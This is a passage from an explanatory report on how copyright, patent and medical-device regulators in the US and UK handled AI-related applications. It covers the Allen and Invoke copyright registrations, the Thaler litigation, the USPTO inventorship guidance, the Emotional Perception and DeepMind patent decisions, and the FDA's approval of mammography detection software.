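That doesn't make every user an author. The person who asked for the green dress did not choose its folds or the way light falls on it, and a builder who sends back drawings with corrections is not the architect. But a user who makes enough specific corrections comes closer to the man with the maps, and nobody has said how many are enough. Technology can also reduce users' control. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) reports that the Office considered its case even clearer for systems that rewrite the user's prompt internally before acting on it.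 A general rule about prompts therefore covers some products for which its factual premise has weakened and others for which it has strengthened.

### Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

Jason Allen, an artist in Colorado, applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* on 21 September 2022, six days after the Office had issued the first *Zarya* certificate. His application named him as sole author and did not mention AI, but the picture had drawn national press attention by winning a state art competition, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney. This time the examiner asked the applicant how he had made the work.

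Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. He said his prompts covered subject, tone, colour, composition and period, but would not disclose their wording. His side said that revealing it might be like explaining a magic trick. After finding an image he liked, he enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program.

The examiner accepted that Allen had added creative work of his own and offered to consider a registration limited to that work. Allen declined because he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused the application and upheld the refusal twice on reconsideration, the second time on 5 September 2023. The formal ground was that the picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material that Allen had not disclaimed.

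In September 2024 Allen sued in federal court in Colorado. His best argument, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, is that the Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result, while AI users must show a precision that the Office has never asked of anyone else. The Office answers that the amount of control matters more than the predictability of the result. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that, in the Office's view, when some randomness enters a protected work, the human is still principally responsible for carrying out the idea. This is a fair reply for a photographer who chooses the lens, the angle and the moment, but it is harder to apply to an automatic snapshot, which hardly anyone would refuse to register.

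The Office also told the court that at each stage Allen could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again. Its own account of the facts does not quite support this. It described his use of Midjourney's "variations" feature, which takes a picture the user has chosen and generates four more with a similar style and composition. His choice at that stage did shape what came next. The Office may well be right that this small amount of control was too little, but the result did not depend on chance alone.

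Evidence from an early case can shape a later one. Because Allen withheld his prompts, the Office could not compare his final instruction with the picture it produced. It relied instead on what it knew about Midjourney in general, including examples from its correspondence over *Zarya*, such as the bunny pictures. This was reasonable because both artists had used the same product in the same year and Allen had withheld the better evidence, but it would not be reasonable if an applicant had used a different tool.

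The refusal itself is disputed, and the Office has the stronger case because it offered Allen protection for the part he could show was his. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December.

The ruling may not settle much about newer tools, whichever side wins. In a case of this kind, the court considers only the information the agency had when it decided, and the Office has told the judge that the case does not concern the models of 2025. The judge can correct a mistake about Midjourney in 2022, but updating the general rule is still up to the Office.

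### A Single Piece of American Cheese

The Office reached a different result on a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. *A Single Piece of American Cheese* came from Invoke, which sells image-generation software, and its chief executive, Kent Keirsey. Keirsey started with a generated image and changed it about 35 times by *inpainting*. In inpainting, the user marks one area of a picture and writes a prompt for it, and the program fills in only that area.

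The Office first refused the application for lack of human authorship. Invoke asked for reconsideration and sent a time-lapse video of the picture being made. On 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report, the Office registered the picture. The registration covers the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of material generated by artificial intelligence". The Office had protected the layout of *Zarya* on the same principle, and here applied it within a single image.

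Allen had entered many more prompts than Keirsey, so effort does not explain the difference, and American copyright law gives no credit for effort anyway. Each of Keirsey's edits left the earlier ones in place, so the finished picture contained one person's decisions about what should go where, as the video proved. Keirsey's copyright covers only the arrangement, and others remain free to use the individual fragments.

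Whether the first refusal was an agency error depends on what the examiner knew, or could have learned by sending a letter like the one Allen received. The finished picture doesn't show how it was made. Under a general rule that AI-generated images lack an author, an examiner who has only the picture will refuse the application, and the applicant must then produce evidence of the process. Invoke had a commercial reason to do that and had kept a recording, but many artists will have neither.

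The Office still registers AI-assisted works under the guidance. By January 2025 it had counted hundreds of registrations for works that incorporate AI-generated material, and a year later it counted thousands for works created using AI. It continues to exclude output for which the applicant can show only prompts.

### How Thaler v. Perlmutter ended

Stephen Thaler's lawsuit over the refusal to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* tested only the premise that an author must be human. On 18 August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal and called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright" (PetaPixel, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case*, 2026).

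The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed her ruling in March 2025. It found the requirement of a human author in the text of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren after the author dies. Provisions like these make sense only if the author is human. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That refusal sets no precedent, so the D.C. Circuit's judgment remains the leading authority.

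Thaler lost at every stage, which strongly supports the Office's reading of the law. But the judgment does not settle whether writing prompts can make someone an author, since Thaler had insisted that no human contributed. In court he argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals judges would not consider this because he had not argued it to the Office. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* describes Allen's suit as the case that may answer the question about prompts.

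### A test for inventors, and its withdrawal

The US Patent and Trademark Office had a similar gap to fill. In August 2022 the federal appeals court that hears patent cases rejected Thaler's attempt to name DABUS as an inventor, holding that an inventor must be a natural person. The ruling settled cases in which no human claims to be an inventor, but left open the much more common ones in which a person and an AI system each contribute part of the invention.

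President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave the Patent Office 120 days to provide an answer. It published its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* on 13 February 2024. The guidance took effect that day, with comments invited afterwards. Inventions made with AI could be patented, the Office wrote, provided that at least one human had contributed significantly to each claim. (A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing.)

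To decide what was significant, the Office borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 appeal about who had invented an artificial lens for the eye. Courts use the *Pannu* factors to decide whether one of several people counts as a joint inventor. The person must have:

- contributed in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or to its *reduction to practice*, which means making it work;
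- made a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
- done more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

Although the Office knew that an AI system could not be a joint inventor, it applied the joint-inventorship factors even to someone working alone with an AI system, and so in effect measured the person against the machine. The analogy had some merit, since joint invention is where courts have asked how small a share of an invention a person can supply and still be an inventor.

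On 28 November 2025 the Patent Office rescinded the whole document and replaced it with the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. Under the new version, the *Pannu* factors apply only among people. They don't apply to one person working with an AI system, because there is no second inventor. The Office put AI systems in the same category as laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and told examiners to apply the ordinary test of *conception*: whether the inventor had formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

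The two versions can give different answers for the same invention. Suppose a chemist wants a rubber seal that stays flexible at minus 60 degrees. She types that requirement into an AI system, which suggests forty formulas, and she has ten made. One stays flexible but cracks after a week. She works out that a particular additive will stop the cracking. Her patent application covers the formula as the AI system suggested it in claim 1 and the formula with her additive in claim 2.

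Claim 2 is fairly safe under the 2024 guidance, because the additive was her idea and it turned a failing material into a usable one. Claim 1 is doubtful. The Office had written that merely posing a problem to an AI system was not enough, and neither was recognising the value of the output or simply making it, but that a carefully constructed prompt or a successful experiment on the output could be a significant contribution. Her prompt only stated a goal, so she would have to rely on her laboratory tests, and an examiner who knew all the facts might well reject the claim.

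Under the 2025 guidance, nobody compares her contribution with the AI system's. Claim 2 is again fairly safe, because she had the complete formula in mind, including the part that made it last. Claim 1 now has a better chance. If the AI system counts as laboratory equipment, she resembles a scientist who runs thousands of compounds through a screening machine and recognises the one that works. But the conception test, taken literally, is the stricter of the two. She had no definite idea of the claim 1 formula until she read it on a screen, and a judge in a later lawsuit might hold that she did not conceive it by reading it.

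In practice an examiner would probably never consider the question under either version. The Patent Office presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors, and it did not routinely require applicants to report their use of AI.

### Was the 2024 test an error?

The three questions for separating an error from a change of policy have mixed answers here. It is uncertain whether the 2024 guidance was wrong on the law at the time. The Office had extended *Pannu*, a case about joint inventors, to people who had no joint inventor. No court had approved the extension or ruled it out when the Office withdrew it.

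The Office argued in 2025 that the factors do not apply where only one human is involved. This implies that the earlier guidance had misapplied them, which is close to admitting an error, but the timing weakens that reading. President Trump had revoked the Biden order in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under it, and John Squires had become the Patent Office's director that September. The reversal would probably not have come when it did under the old leadership. It is best described as a policy change supported by a respectable legal argument, and the original test as a disputed decision.

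The Copyright Office's rule is a useful comparison because it survived the same change of government. In January 2026 the government was still defending the Office's Biden-era position in court, on much the same grounds. This suggests that the rule's supporters were not simply following one administration's priorities, though it doesn't prove that the rule is right.

People may have lost patent rights under the 2024 test without any record of it. For 21 months, a careful lawyer had reason to advise a client like the chemist to drop claim 1. If the patent has since issued without that claim, the formula may now belong to the public. There is no decision to overturn, because no examiner rejected the claim.

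### The case for early rules

Both offices could have waited. The best argument against waiting is that applications were already arriving, and American authors generally have to register a work, or at least apply and be refused, before they can sue for copying. Without guidance, examiners would have given different answers to similar applicants, and honest applicants would not have known what to put on the form. Some would have registered too much, as Kashtanova did with *Zarya*, and learned in a lawsuit years later that the certificate was worth little.

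Waiting would not necessarily have produced a better rule. The Copyright Office spent 17 months on its public inquiry, and within about two months of its report, companies had released image models that weakened one of the report's factual premises. When a technology changes this quickly, there is no obvious point at which an agency can conclude that it has settled.

The defence is convincing for rules about what applicants must disclose. These are useful immediately, cost little, and give the agency the information it needs to improve its other rules. The defence is weaker for rules about who qualifies, because people who read such a rule and give up leave the agency no case that could show it was mistaken. The wording of a rule can make it easier to challenge. The Copyright Office tied its conclusion on prompts to the technology then available, so an applicant with a newer tool can argue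 that the premise no longer holds without attacking the rule. But the Office did not set a date to review that premise, and until it does, each applicant has to make the argument, and pay for it, separately.

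## AI inventions refused under tests written for ordinary software

The American offices wrote their rules on authors and inventors with AI in mind. More often, an agency has only an old legal class, such as "computer program", and a test that judges devised for earlier members of that class. An agency makes a *category mistake* when it puts a new technology into the class without asking whether the test fits. It can then decide the case wrongly even if the technology belongs in the class.

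Patent law had this difficulty with software long before AI. Under the UK Patents Act 1977, computer programs, mathematical methods, artistic works and ways of presenting information are not inventions, but the Act excludes them only "as such". A washing machine run by a program can still be patented, and British courts have argued for decades about where a program ends and a technical invention begins. The Act implements the European Patent Convention, a treaty that the European Patent Office (EPO) also applies, so British and European officials are interpreting the same rule.

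### A recommender trained on pairs of files

The company Emotional Perception AI wants a patent on a system that recommends music, video, pictures or text. Existing music sites tend to rely on categories that people have assigned, such as rock or folk. The company's system looks for tracks that listeners would describe in similar emotional terms, whatever the genre. The appeal judge Birss (2024), in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited*, explains how it works:

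1. The developers collect pairs of tracks with written descriptions. A language-processing network turns each description into a point in a notional space, where similar descriptions lie close together.
2. An audio network, the one the company wants to protect, places the same tracks in another space according to properties that a machine can measure, such as tone, speed and loudness.
3. Training compares the two distances for each pair and adjusts the audio network's weights to bring its distance closer to the one between the descriptions.
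4. The developers freeze the weights. The audio network can now place a track that nobody has described, and the system recommends its nearest neighbours.

Suppose listeners call both a Portuguese fado and a slow blues mournful, so the descriptions are only 0.2 apart, but the recordings sound different and start 0.9 apart. Training adjusts the audio network's weights until the distance between the recordings is closer to 0.2. After many such pairs, the network has learned which measurable properties of a recording go with a mournful description.

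### The 2022 refusal

On 22 June 2022 Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO), refused the application. Hearing officers decide cases that an examiner and an applicant cannot settle between them. Thorpe used a test from *Aerotel*, a 2006 Court of Appeal judgment:

1. Work out what the patent claim covers.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually added to human knowledge.
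3. Ask whether that addition falls solely within the excluded matter.
4. Check whether the addition is technical.

Thorpe accepted that the system was simpler and faster than the closest earlier one, which needed more networks. He identified what it added as a network-based system for better recommendations. According to the patent attorneys Keltie, he decided that this was more than a mathematical method, because the network had a specific use, but was still only a computer program. The better recommendations did not help the company's case, because he regarded the qualities that make a track worth recommending as subjective and cognitive.

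Thorpe would probably have refused a conventional music recommendation program on the same grounds, and he had no authority to replace a test set by the Court of Appeal.

### Two opposite instructions in eight months

The company appealed to the High Court, where the office's lawyers argued that a neural network built directly into electronic circuits is a computer but conceded that it has no program. The judge, Sir Anthony Mann, understood them to mean that no human had written its instructions. He reasoned that a network running as software on an ordinary computer does the same thing as one built in circuits, so it has no program either. On 21 November 2023 he set the refusal aside. The Supreme Court justices Briggs and Leggatt (2026) trace his conclusion to that concession in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*.

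UKIPO's *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023), issued eight days after Mann's ruling, told examiners not to raise the program exclusion against inventions involving a neural network. The office also appealed. In the Court of Appeal it dropped the concession and argued that the weights are the program, because a machine with different weights processes the same information differently. Birss and two colleagues agreed, and restored the refusal on 19 July 2024.

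Six days later, UKIPO's *Examining patent applications involving artificial neural networks* (2024) withdrew the office's earlier instruction. It told examiners to treat neural networks like any other software and to apply *Aerotel*. Birss had stressed that such inventions could still qualify for patents and were in "no better and no worse position" than other software.

For nearly eight months, therefore, examiners had to disregard the exclusion. An examiner who reached a network application in March 2024 could not consider it, while a colleague who took up a similar application that August had to. Any patent the office granted during those months remained in force unless somebody challenged it, so the reversals could have produced wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals.

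CIPA, the professional body for British patent attorneys, told the Supreme Court in June 2025 that the UK Intellectual Property Office had amended its manual and its AI guidelines after the High Court ruling and again after the appeal. It also complained that the office relied too literally on five "signposts" from a 2009 case about when software is technical. CIPA argued that the signposts were never meant as conditions and were increasingly outdated.

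Each instruction accurately reflected the latest judgment, so neither was an agency error. But the office did not warn applicants in the 2023 notice that its answer might change back, although an appeal was an obvious possibility.

Other software applicants received more consistent but unfavourable answers. DAACI applied to patent a system for composing music automatically and received a series of reports between May 2022 and July 2025. According to the hearing officer, Andrew Rose, the examiner considered the case law as it stood at each report and concluded that the invention was a program as such.

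### The Supreme Court agrees on the class and rejects the test

On 11 February 2026 five Supreme Court justices unanimously decided that the office had classified the invention correctly. The company had argued that a program is a sequence of logical instructions for a central processing unit, and that a trained network contains no such sequence. Briggs and Leggatt answered that this definition would tie the treaty to the kind of computer that is common now and leave out analogue and quantum machines. They defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.

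A neural network fits that description because its weights, the arrangement of its neurons and the function each neuron applies together determine what the machine does with an input. The justices did not think it mattered that training had set the weights, because computers routinely generate programs. A compiler, for instance, turns a programmer's text into the code a machine runs.

The justices did correct the Court of Appeal on one point. Birss had defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and had described a neural network as such a machine. CIPA objected that a basic oven, which compares its temperature with the dial setting, would count as a computer under this definition. The justices agreed that the definition was too broad. They held that a neural network is an abstract model that different kinds of hardware can run.

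The office still lost, because the justices rejected *Aerotel*. Under the treaty, the question is whether the subject matter of a claim is an invention. The *Aerotel* test depended on what the inventor had contributed, and so partly on whether the thing was new and inventive, which are separate conditions under the treaty. In March 2021, in G1/19, the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal had endorsed an "any hardware" approach, under which a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical device. The recommender needs a computer, a database, a communications network and a user's device, so the justices held that it was an invention and that the office had been wrong to refuse it for the reason it gave.

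Any computer can count as an invention under the EPO's approach, but the exclusion returns at a later stage. When examiners ask whether an invention is new and inventive, they ignore features that do nothing towards solving a technical problem. A new story printed in a book would count as an invention, but it would fail at this later stage because examiners would ignore the story, and there is nothing inventive about paper and ink. The *Aerotel* judges had thought the first stage was no test at all, since such a book would pass it. They had also called an early version of the method of ignoring features "not intellectually honest".

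Briggs and Leggatt thought the EPO's reading had real merit but did not have to decide which approach was better. The Enlarged Board's decisions do not bind British courts, but the courts follow them unless convinced that a decision is wrong or beyond the bounds of reasonable disagreement.

A neural network is a computer program, contrary to what the company had argued. The mistake was in the test for programs, which was as wrong for an ordinary spreadsheet as for a neural network.

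### An error inherited from a court

A court has overruled the 2022 refusal on a point of law, and the law as the Supreme Court later stated it already applied when Thorpe decided the case. The refusal was therefore an agency error, but the mistake came from a 2006 Court of Appeal decision that hearing officers had to follow.

In November 2006, a month after *Aerotel* set out the test, an EPO appeal board wrote that the approach was inconsistent with a good-faith reading of the treaty. Lord Justice Jacob, who gave the *Aerotel* judgment, had foreseen a conflict. He suggested that if the EPO's Enlarged Board ever ruled on the question, a case might go straight to the highest UK court, skipping the Court of Appeal.

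The Enlarged Board ruled in G1/19 15 months before Thorpe's decision, but neither side argued against *Aerotel* before Thorpe, Mann or the Court of Appeal. Birss noted in 2024 that nobody had suggested departing from English case law because of G1/19. The company could have raised the point and had the stronger motive, but the office had more reason to keep track of the treaty because it applies the same provisions every day.

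When the question reached the Supreme Court, the office defended the old test. It argued that nobody had produced a case that would have come out differently under the EPO's approach, so a change would disrupt its work for no benefit. The organisations supporting a change said that there were such cases but gave no details. Briggs and Leggatt replied that a party asking the court to follow the treaty does not have to prove that doing so will affect results. They said that justice required the change if it would alter outcomes, and that otherwise the only harm would be some retraining.

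That is a good legal answer, but it leaves open how many refusals under the old test were wrong, which depends on how the office applies the new test.

### The new test in use

The office took five months to issue full instructions this time. The earlier rulings had moved one technology into or out of a class, but this one replaced the method for all software. Mathys & Squire's *After Emotional Perception* (2026) calls it the most significant change in this part of UK law for two decades.

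UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), published on 14 July, told examiners to stop using *Aerotel*. They should now object under the exclusion only if a claim involves no technical means. Next, in an "intermediate step", they go through the claim feature by feature and set aside whatever does not contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole. Finally, they ask whether the invention is new and whether the remaining differences from earlier work are inventive.

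The intermediate step is the most important part of the test. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), nobody had ever applied it in the UK. The justices declined to define it further because they had heard no detailed argument about it. The UK patent office suggested that examiners might find the EPO's guidelines helpful.

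One of the first contested decisions, on 29 July 2026, concerned boats, not AI. FLIR Belgium had applied to patent an on-screen dial that shows only the part of the scale around the current reading, such as the wind angle. When the reading moves far enough, the display shifts to another part of the scale after a short delay, to prevent flicker. The hearing officer, Dowell (2026), recounts in *BL O/0673/26* that in May 2024 the examiner dropped an objection that the dial was not new and argued instead that the invention was only a program and a presentation of information. The Supreme Court ruling made that argument untenable because the claim included a vehicle, a display and sensors.

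In March 2026 the examiner assessed the dial again under the new approach. The examiner excluded most of its features at the intermediate step, as mere presentation of information, and concluded that what remained was not inventive. The old objection still applied after the change of law, but at a later stage.

Dowell disagreed with most of the filtering. She kept the features that linked the display to sensor readings. She also kept the delay, because a display that doesn't flicker distracts the operator less. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a New Course for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) reports that she removed only three features, which concerned the panning animation and the display of the dial's centre. She sent the case back because the examiner had not asked what a skilled person in the field would already have known. The decision does not give FLIR a patent, but its case is now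 much stronger than under the examiner's version of the test.

Emotional Perception's own application also went back to the office. On 28 May 2026 an examiner concluded that it lacked an inventive step, according to GJE's *Emotional Perception the story continues*. At the hearing that followed, the company argued that its training objective was technical because it brought distances between measured properties into line with distances between descriptions. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO*, by patent attorneys who watched the hearing, reports that the office asked whether a similar network would also be technical if a bank trained it on court judgments and past loan applications to do a loan officer's work.

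If the company said yes, it would be claiming that a business decision becomes technical once a network makes it. If it said no, the technical character would have to come from the audio and video files rather than the training objective it relied on. The attorneys noticed another problem: the more the company stressed better recommendations, the easier it became to treat the training method as serving a non-technical purpose and filter it out.

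The office seems to have refused the company's application again, judging by the headline of World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026), from about the beginning of October. A second refusal would lend some support to the office's claim that the old test often gave the same results as the EPO's, but it would not make the 2022 refusal correct, because the company was entitled to a decision under the right test then.

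### Applications already refused for good

GJE's *Digest of 2025 UKIPO decisions on the patentability of computer implemented inventions* records that hearing officers refused ten software applications in 2025 for lack of a technical contribution. Every applicant in that group who reached a published decision lost. In all ten cases, the officers applied the test that the Supreme Court rejected weeks or months later.

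Under the July 2026 notice, examiners must reconsider an outstanding *Aerotel* objection if the applicant responds to it, but the office made no arrangement for applications it had finally refused. An applicant normally has 28 days to appeal against a hearing officer's decision, and after that needs the court's permission to appeal late. Filing the application again usually fails, because the published version of the original now counts as earlier work.

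The justices acknowledged that overruling *Aerotel* would have retrospective effect, but thought this would cause fewer problems because no differences in outcome had been proven. The correction helps applicants who kept their applications alive. FLIR did so only by extending its deadline, and it had to ask for another extension while Dowell was considering the case.

The loss is probably smaller than the number of refusals suggests. Some of the inventions would have failed under the new test as well. CIPA pointed out that most patents in force in the UK come through the EPO, which was already using the other approach. A company that had applied there could have obtained UK protection even if the British office had refused its application. Applicants who had filed only in the UK were the most exposed to the error, and they are also the most likely to have lacked the money for an appeal.

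### DeepMind's method for learning without forgetting

American patent law has a similar problem, although its exclusion of abstract ideas comes from the courts rather than the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, judges have asked whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, whether the claim adds something inventive. This test poses a problem for neural networks because they all run on mathematics, which counts as abstract.

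*Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a patent application by the AI company DeepMind for a method of reducing *catastrophic forgetting*. A neural network trained on one task and then another usually gets worse at the first, because the new training overwrites weights that the first task depended on. DeepMind's method estimates how important each weight is to the first task, then penalises changes to the important weights while training the network on the second.

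Kirkpatrick, Pascanu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2017) published a form of this method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Training tries to minimise the following total:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the network's error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task overall.

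Suppose a network has two weights, both at 1.0 after the old task, and λ is 2, so λ/2 is 1. Weight 1 has an importance of 8 and weight 2 an importance of 0.5. Raising either weight to 1.5 would reduce the error on the new task by 1. Raising weight 1 adds a penalty of 8 × 0.5², which is 2, so the total gets worse by 1. Raising weight 2 adds a penalty of only 0.125, so the total improves by 0.875. Training will therefore mostly change weight 2 and leave weight 1 almost where it was.

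### A rejection that nobody had asked for

The examiner had rejected DeepMind's claims as obvious, and DeepMind appealed to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the US Patent and Trademark Office's internal tribunal. In March 2025 the board upheld that rejection and added another, deciding that the claims were directed to an abstract idea, a mathematical calculation carried out on ordinary computer components. DeepMind asked for a rehearing, and in July the board refused to change its decision.

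On 26 September 2025 an Appeals Review Panel that included Squires, the new director, set the new rejection aside. The director can convene such a panel to review the board's work. The panel accepted that the claims contained mathematics but found that they improved the operation of the network itself, which could learn tasks in succession while using less storage. It relied on *Enfish v. Microsoft*, a 2016 decision in which the federal appeals court for patents upheld claims to a better way of organising a database. It faulted the board for not adequately explaining why it treated machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm and the rest of the claim as generic components.

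DeepMind won the argument about eligibility but still had no patent, because the obviousness rejection stood. The decision mattered more to other applicants, because the office made it precedential in November 2025, which binds the board in later cases, and in December announced changes to the examiners' manual to reflect it.

### Correction or new policy?

The board's decision was probably wrong on the law available in March 2025. *Enfish* had been decided nine years earlier, and DeepMind's application explained what the method improved and how. A tribunal that raises a new objection on its own initiative has a particular duty to deal with such evidence. The board came close to a category mistake when it classed the method as mathematics without looking hard enough at whether this mathematics made a machine work better.

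The courts were moving in a different direction from the new director. In April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the federal appeals court for patents rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent when the patent discloses no improvement to the methods themselves. That holding does not exclude DeepMind's application, which describes a change in how a network learns.

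The change of leadership nevertheless affected the result. The board had refused a rehearing in July, and the reversal came within days of Squires's arrival. The panel also argued that excluding AI inventions would endanger American leadership in the technology, a policy reason that has no bearing on whether DeepMind's claims were abstract. But the shift had started before Squires took over. In August 2025 the office reminded examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if it was more likely than not ineligible.

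The panel's decision to set aside the board's rejection is best classed as the correction of an error, and the instructions based on it as a policy change. A panel that only wanted to correct the board could have left its decision non-precedential. By turning the case into general guidance, the office encouraged examiners to look for improvements in other AI patent applications, including some much closer to Recentive's patents than to DeepMind's.

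The new instructions to examiners make wrongful refusals less likely and wrongful grants more likely. Judges decide eligibility for themselves, so a patent granted on an examiner's generous reading of *Desjardins* can still be invalidated in court. DeepMind had no reason to appeal against a ruling in its favour on eligibility, so a court is more likely to consider the instructions when a patent owner who benefited from them sues a competitor.

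## Mammography software approved on evidence that did not hold in use

Copyright and patent officials mostly interpret statutes, but medical device reviewers also have to predict how a product will perform once thousands of doctors are using it. Their main evidence is the manufacturer's earlier testing. If a product passes a test that does not predict how well it works in practice, the reviewers have *unrepresentative evidence*. Early software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer, is a well-documented example because researchers later measured its performance in hundreds of thousands of women.

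### What the FDA approved in 1998

On 26 June 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection system developed by R2 Technology of California. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, notes that the system's processor had a built-in neural network. A laser scanned the film, the computer looked for possible signs of cancer, and a monitor displayed the image with suspicious areas marked. The radiologist was supposed to read the film unaided, switch on the markers, and then check the marked areas on the original film. The approval order in the FDA's Premarket Approval database limits the system to this second look.

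The FDA (1998) announced that the software had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency relied on the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and on its advisory panel, which endorsed the software unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The FDA estimated that radiologists had overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed, so the claimed gain of almost 8 was equal to most of the roughly 10 overlooked.

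The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival system, Second Look, shows how a manufacturer could arrive at such a figure. The FDA did not send this application to its advisory panel because it largely duplicated information the panel had already reviewed. The main study worked backwards from known cancers:

1. The company collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign, all from women whose cancer came to light at a later screening within two years.
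2. Three radiologists reread the old films without knowing the outcome. In 177 cases, at least one of them wanted further tests at the spot where the cancer later appeared.
3. The software marked the right spot in 62.7% of those 177 cases, or 111.
4. The company discounted each marked cancer according to how many of the three radiologists had picked it out. If two of them had, it counted as two thirds of a cancer. The total came to 80.3.
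5. The company divided 80.3 by 306, the largest number of cancers that could have been visible on the old films, and concluded that the software would reduce missed cancers by at least 26.2%.

Some of these steps were cautious, such as the choice of 306. But no radiologist in the study used the software to find a cancer. The 26.2% was a forecast based on the assumption that a busy radiologist would respond to a correct mark much as the three had when rereading old films. In a clinic, correct marks are rare. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, considered the most optimistic view of such software, that it finds one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. For each extra cancer, it would also place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, and the radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of them while acting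 on the mark for that cancer.

A second study of Second Look measured false alarms. Ten radiologists read 3,946 consecutive mammograms, first alone and then with the software's marks. They asked for further tests in 657 cases (16.6%) before seeing the marks and 677 afterwards, an increase of half a percentage point. But in the months before the study, the same radiologists had asked for further tests in only 13.3% of cases. The FDA's summary attributed the difference to ordinary variation and cited it as further evidence that the software's effect was small. The radiologists may instead have read differently because they were in a study and knew a machine would check them. If so, comparing their readings before and after the marks would miss part of the effect, because the first reading had already changed.

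The FDA had heard warnings about this kind of problem at a public workshop in January 1996, held to start work on guidance for computer-aided diagnosis (FDA 1996). David Zahniser, whose company Cytyc worked on automated Pap smears, said that trials should contain about as much disease as routine practice, because too much affects readers' vigilance. He also said that taking part in any trial makes people more attentive, and asked for trials with two groups, one using the device and one not. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories worried that readers would become complacent. He suggested that the FDA could require studies after approval, including some of specificity, to show how often the devices led to false alarms.

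### Payment spread the software

The FDA decides whether a device may go on sale, but not who pays for it. In 2001, three years after the approval, radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. By then Congress had required Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare increased its payment. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to Lehman and colleagues. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 extra per mammogram and many private insurers paid more than $20, whether or not the software found anything. These payments totaled more than $400 million a year.

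### What happened in ordinary clinics

A *reader study* gives radiologists a fixed set of images and compares their readings with and without the software. It is quick and cheap because the set has a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening does. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, had 19 radiologists read 120 cases. Of these, 31 were cancers that screening had missed, or about one case in four, compared with about one in 200 in real screening. The software raised the share of cancers the radiologists identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised the share of healthy women they called back from 16.9% to 23.9%.

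Measuring outcomes in practice takes much longer, because researchers have to collect readings from working clinics, wait a year, and then check cancer registries to see which women had the disease. In April 2007, nearly nine years after the approval, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published such a study by a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after the change, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

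After the software arrived at the seven facilities, *specificity*, the share of healthy women whom the radiologist clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that the radiologist flags, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance because there were only 156 cancers in that period. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, while cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous, rose from 28% to 37%.

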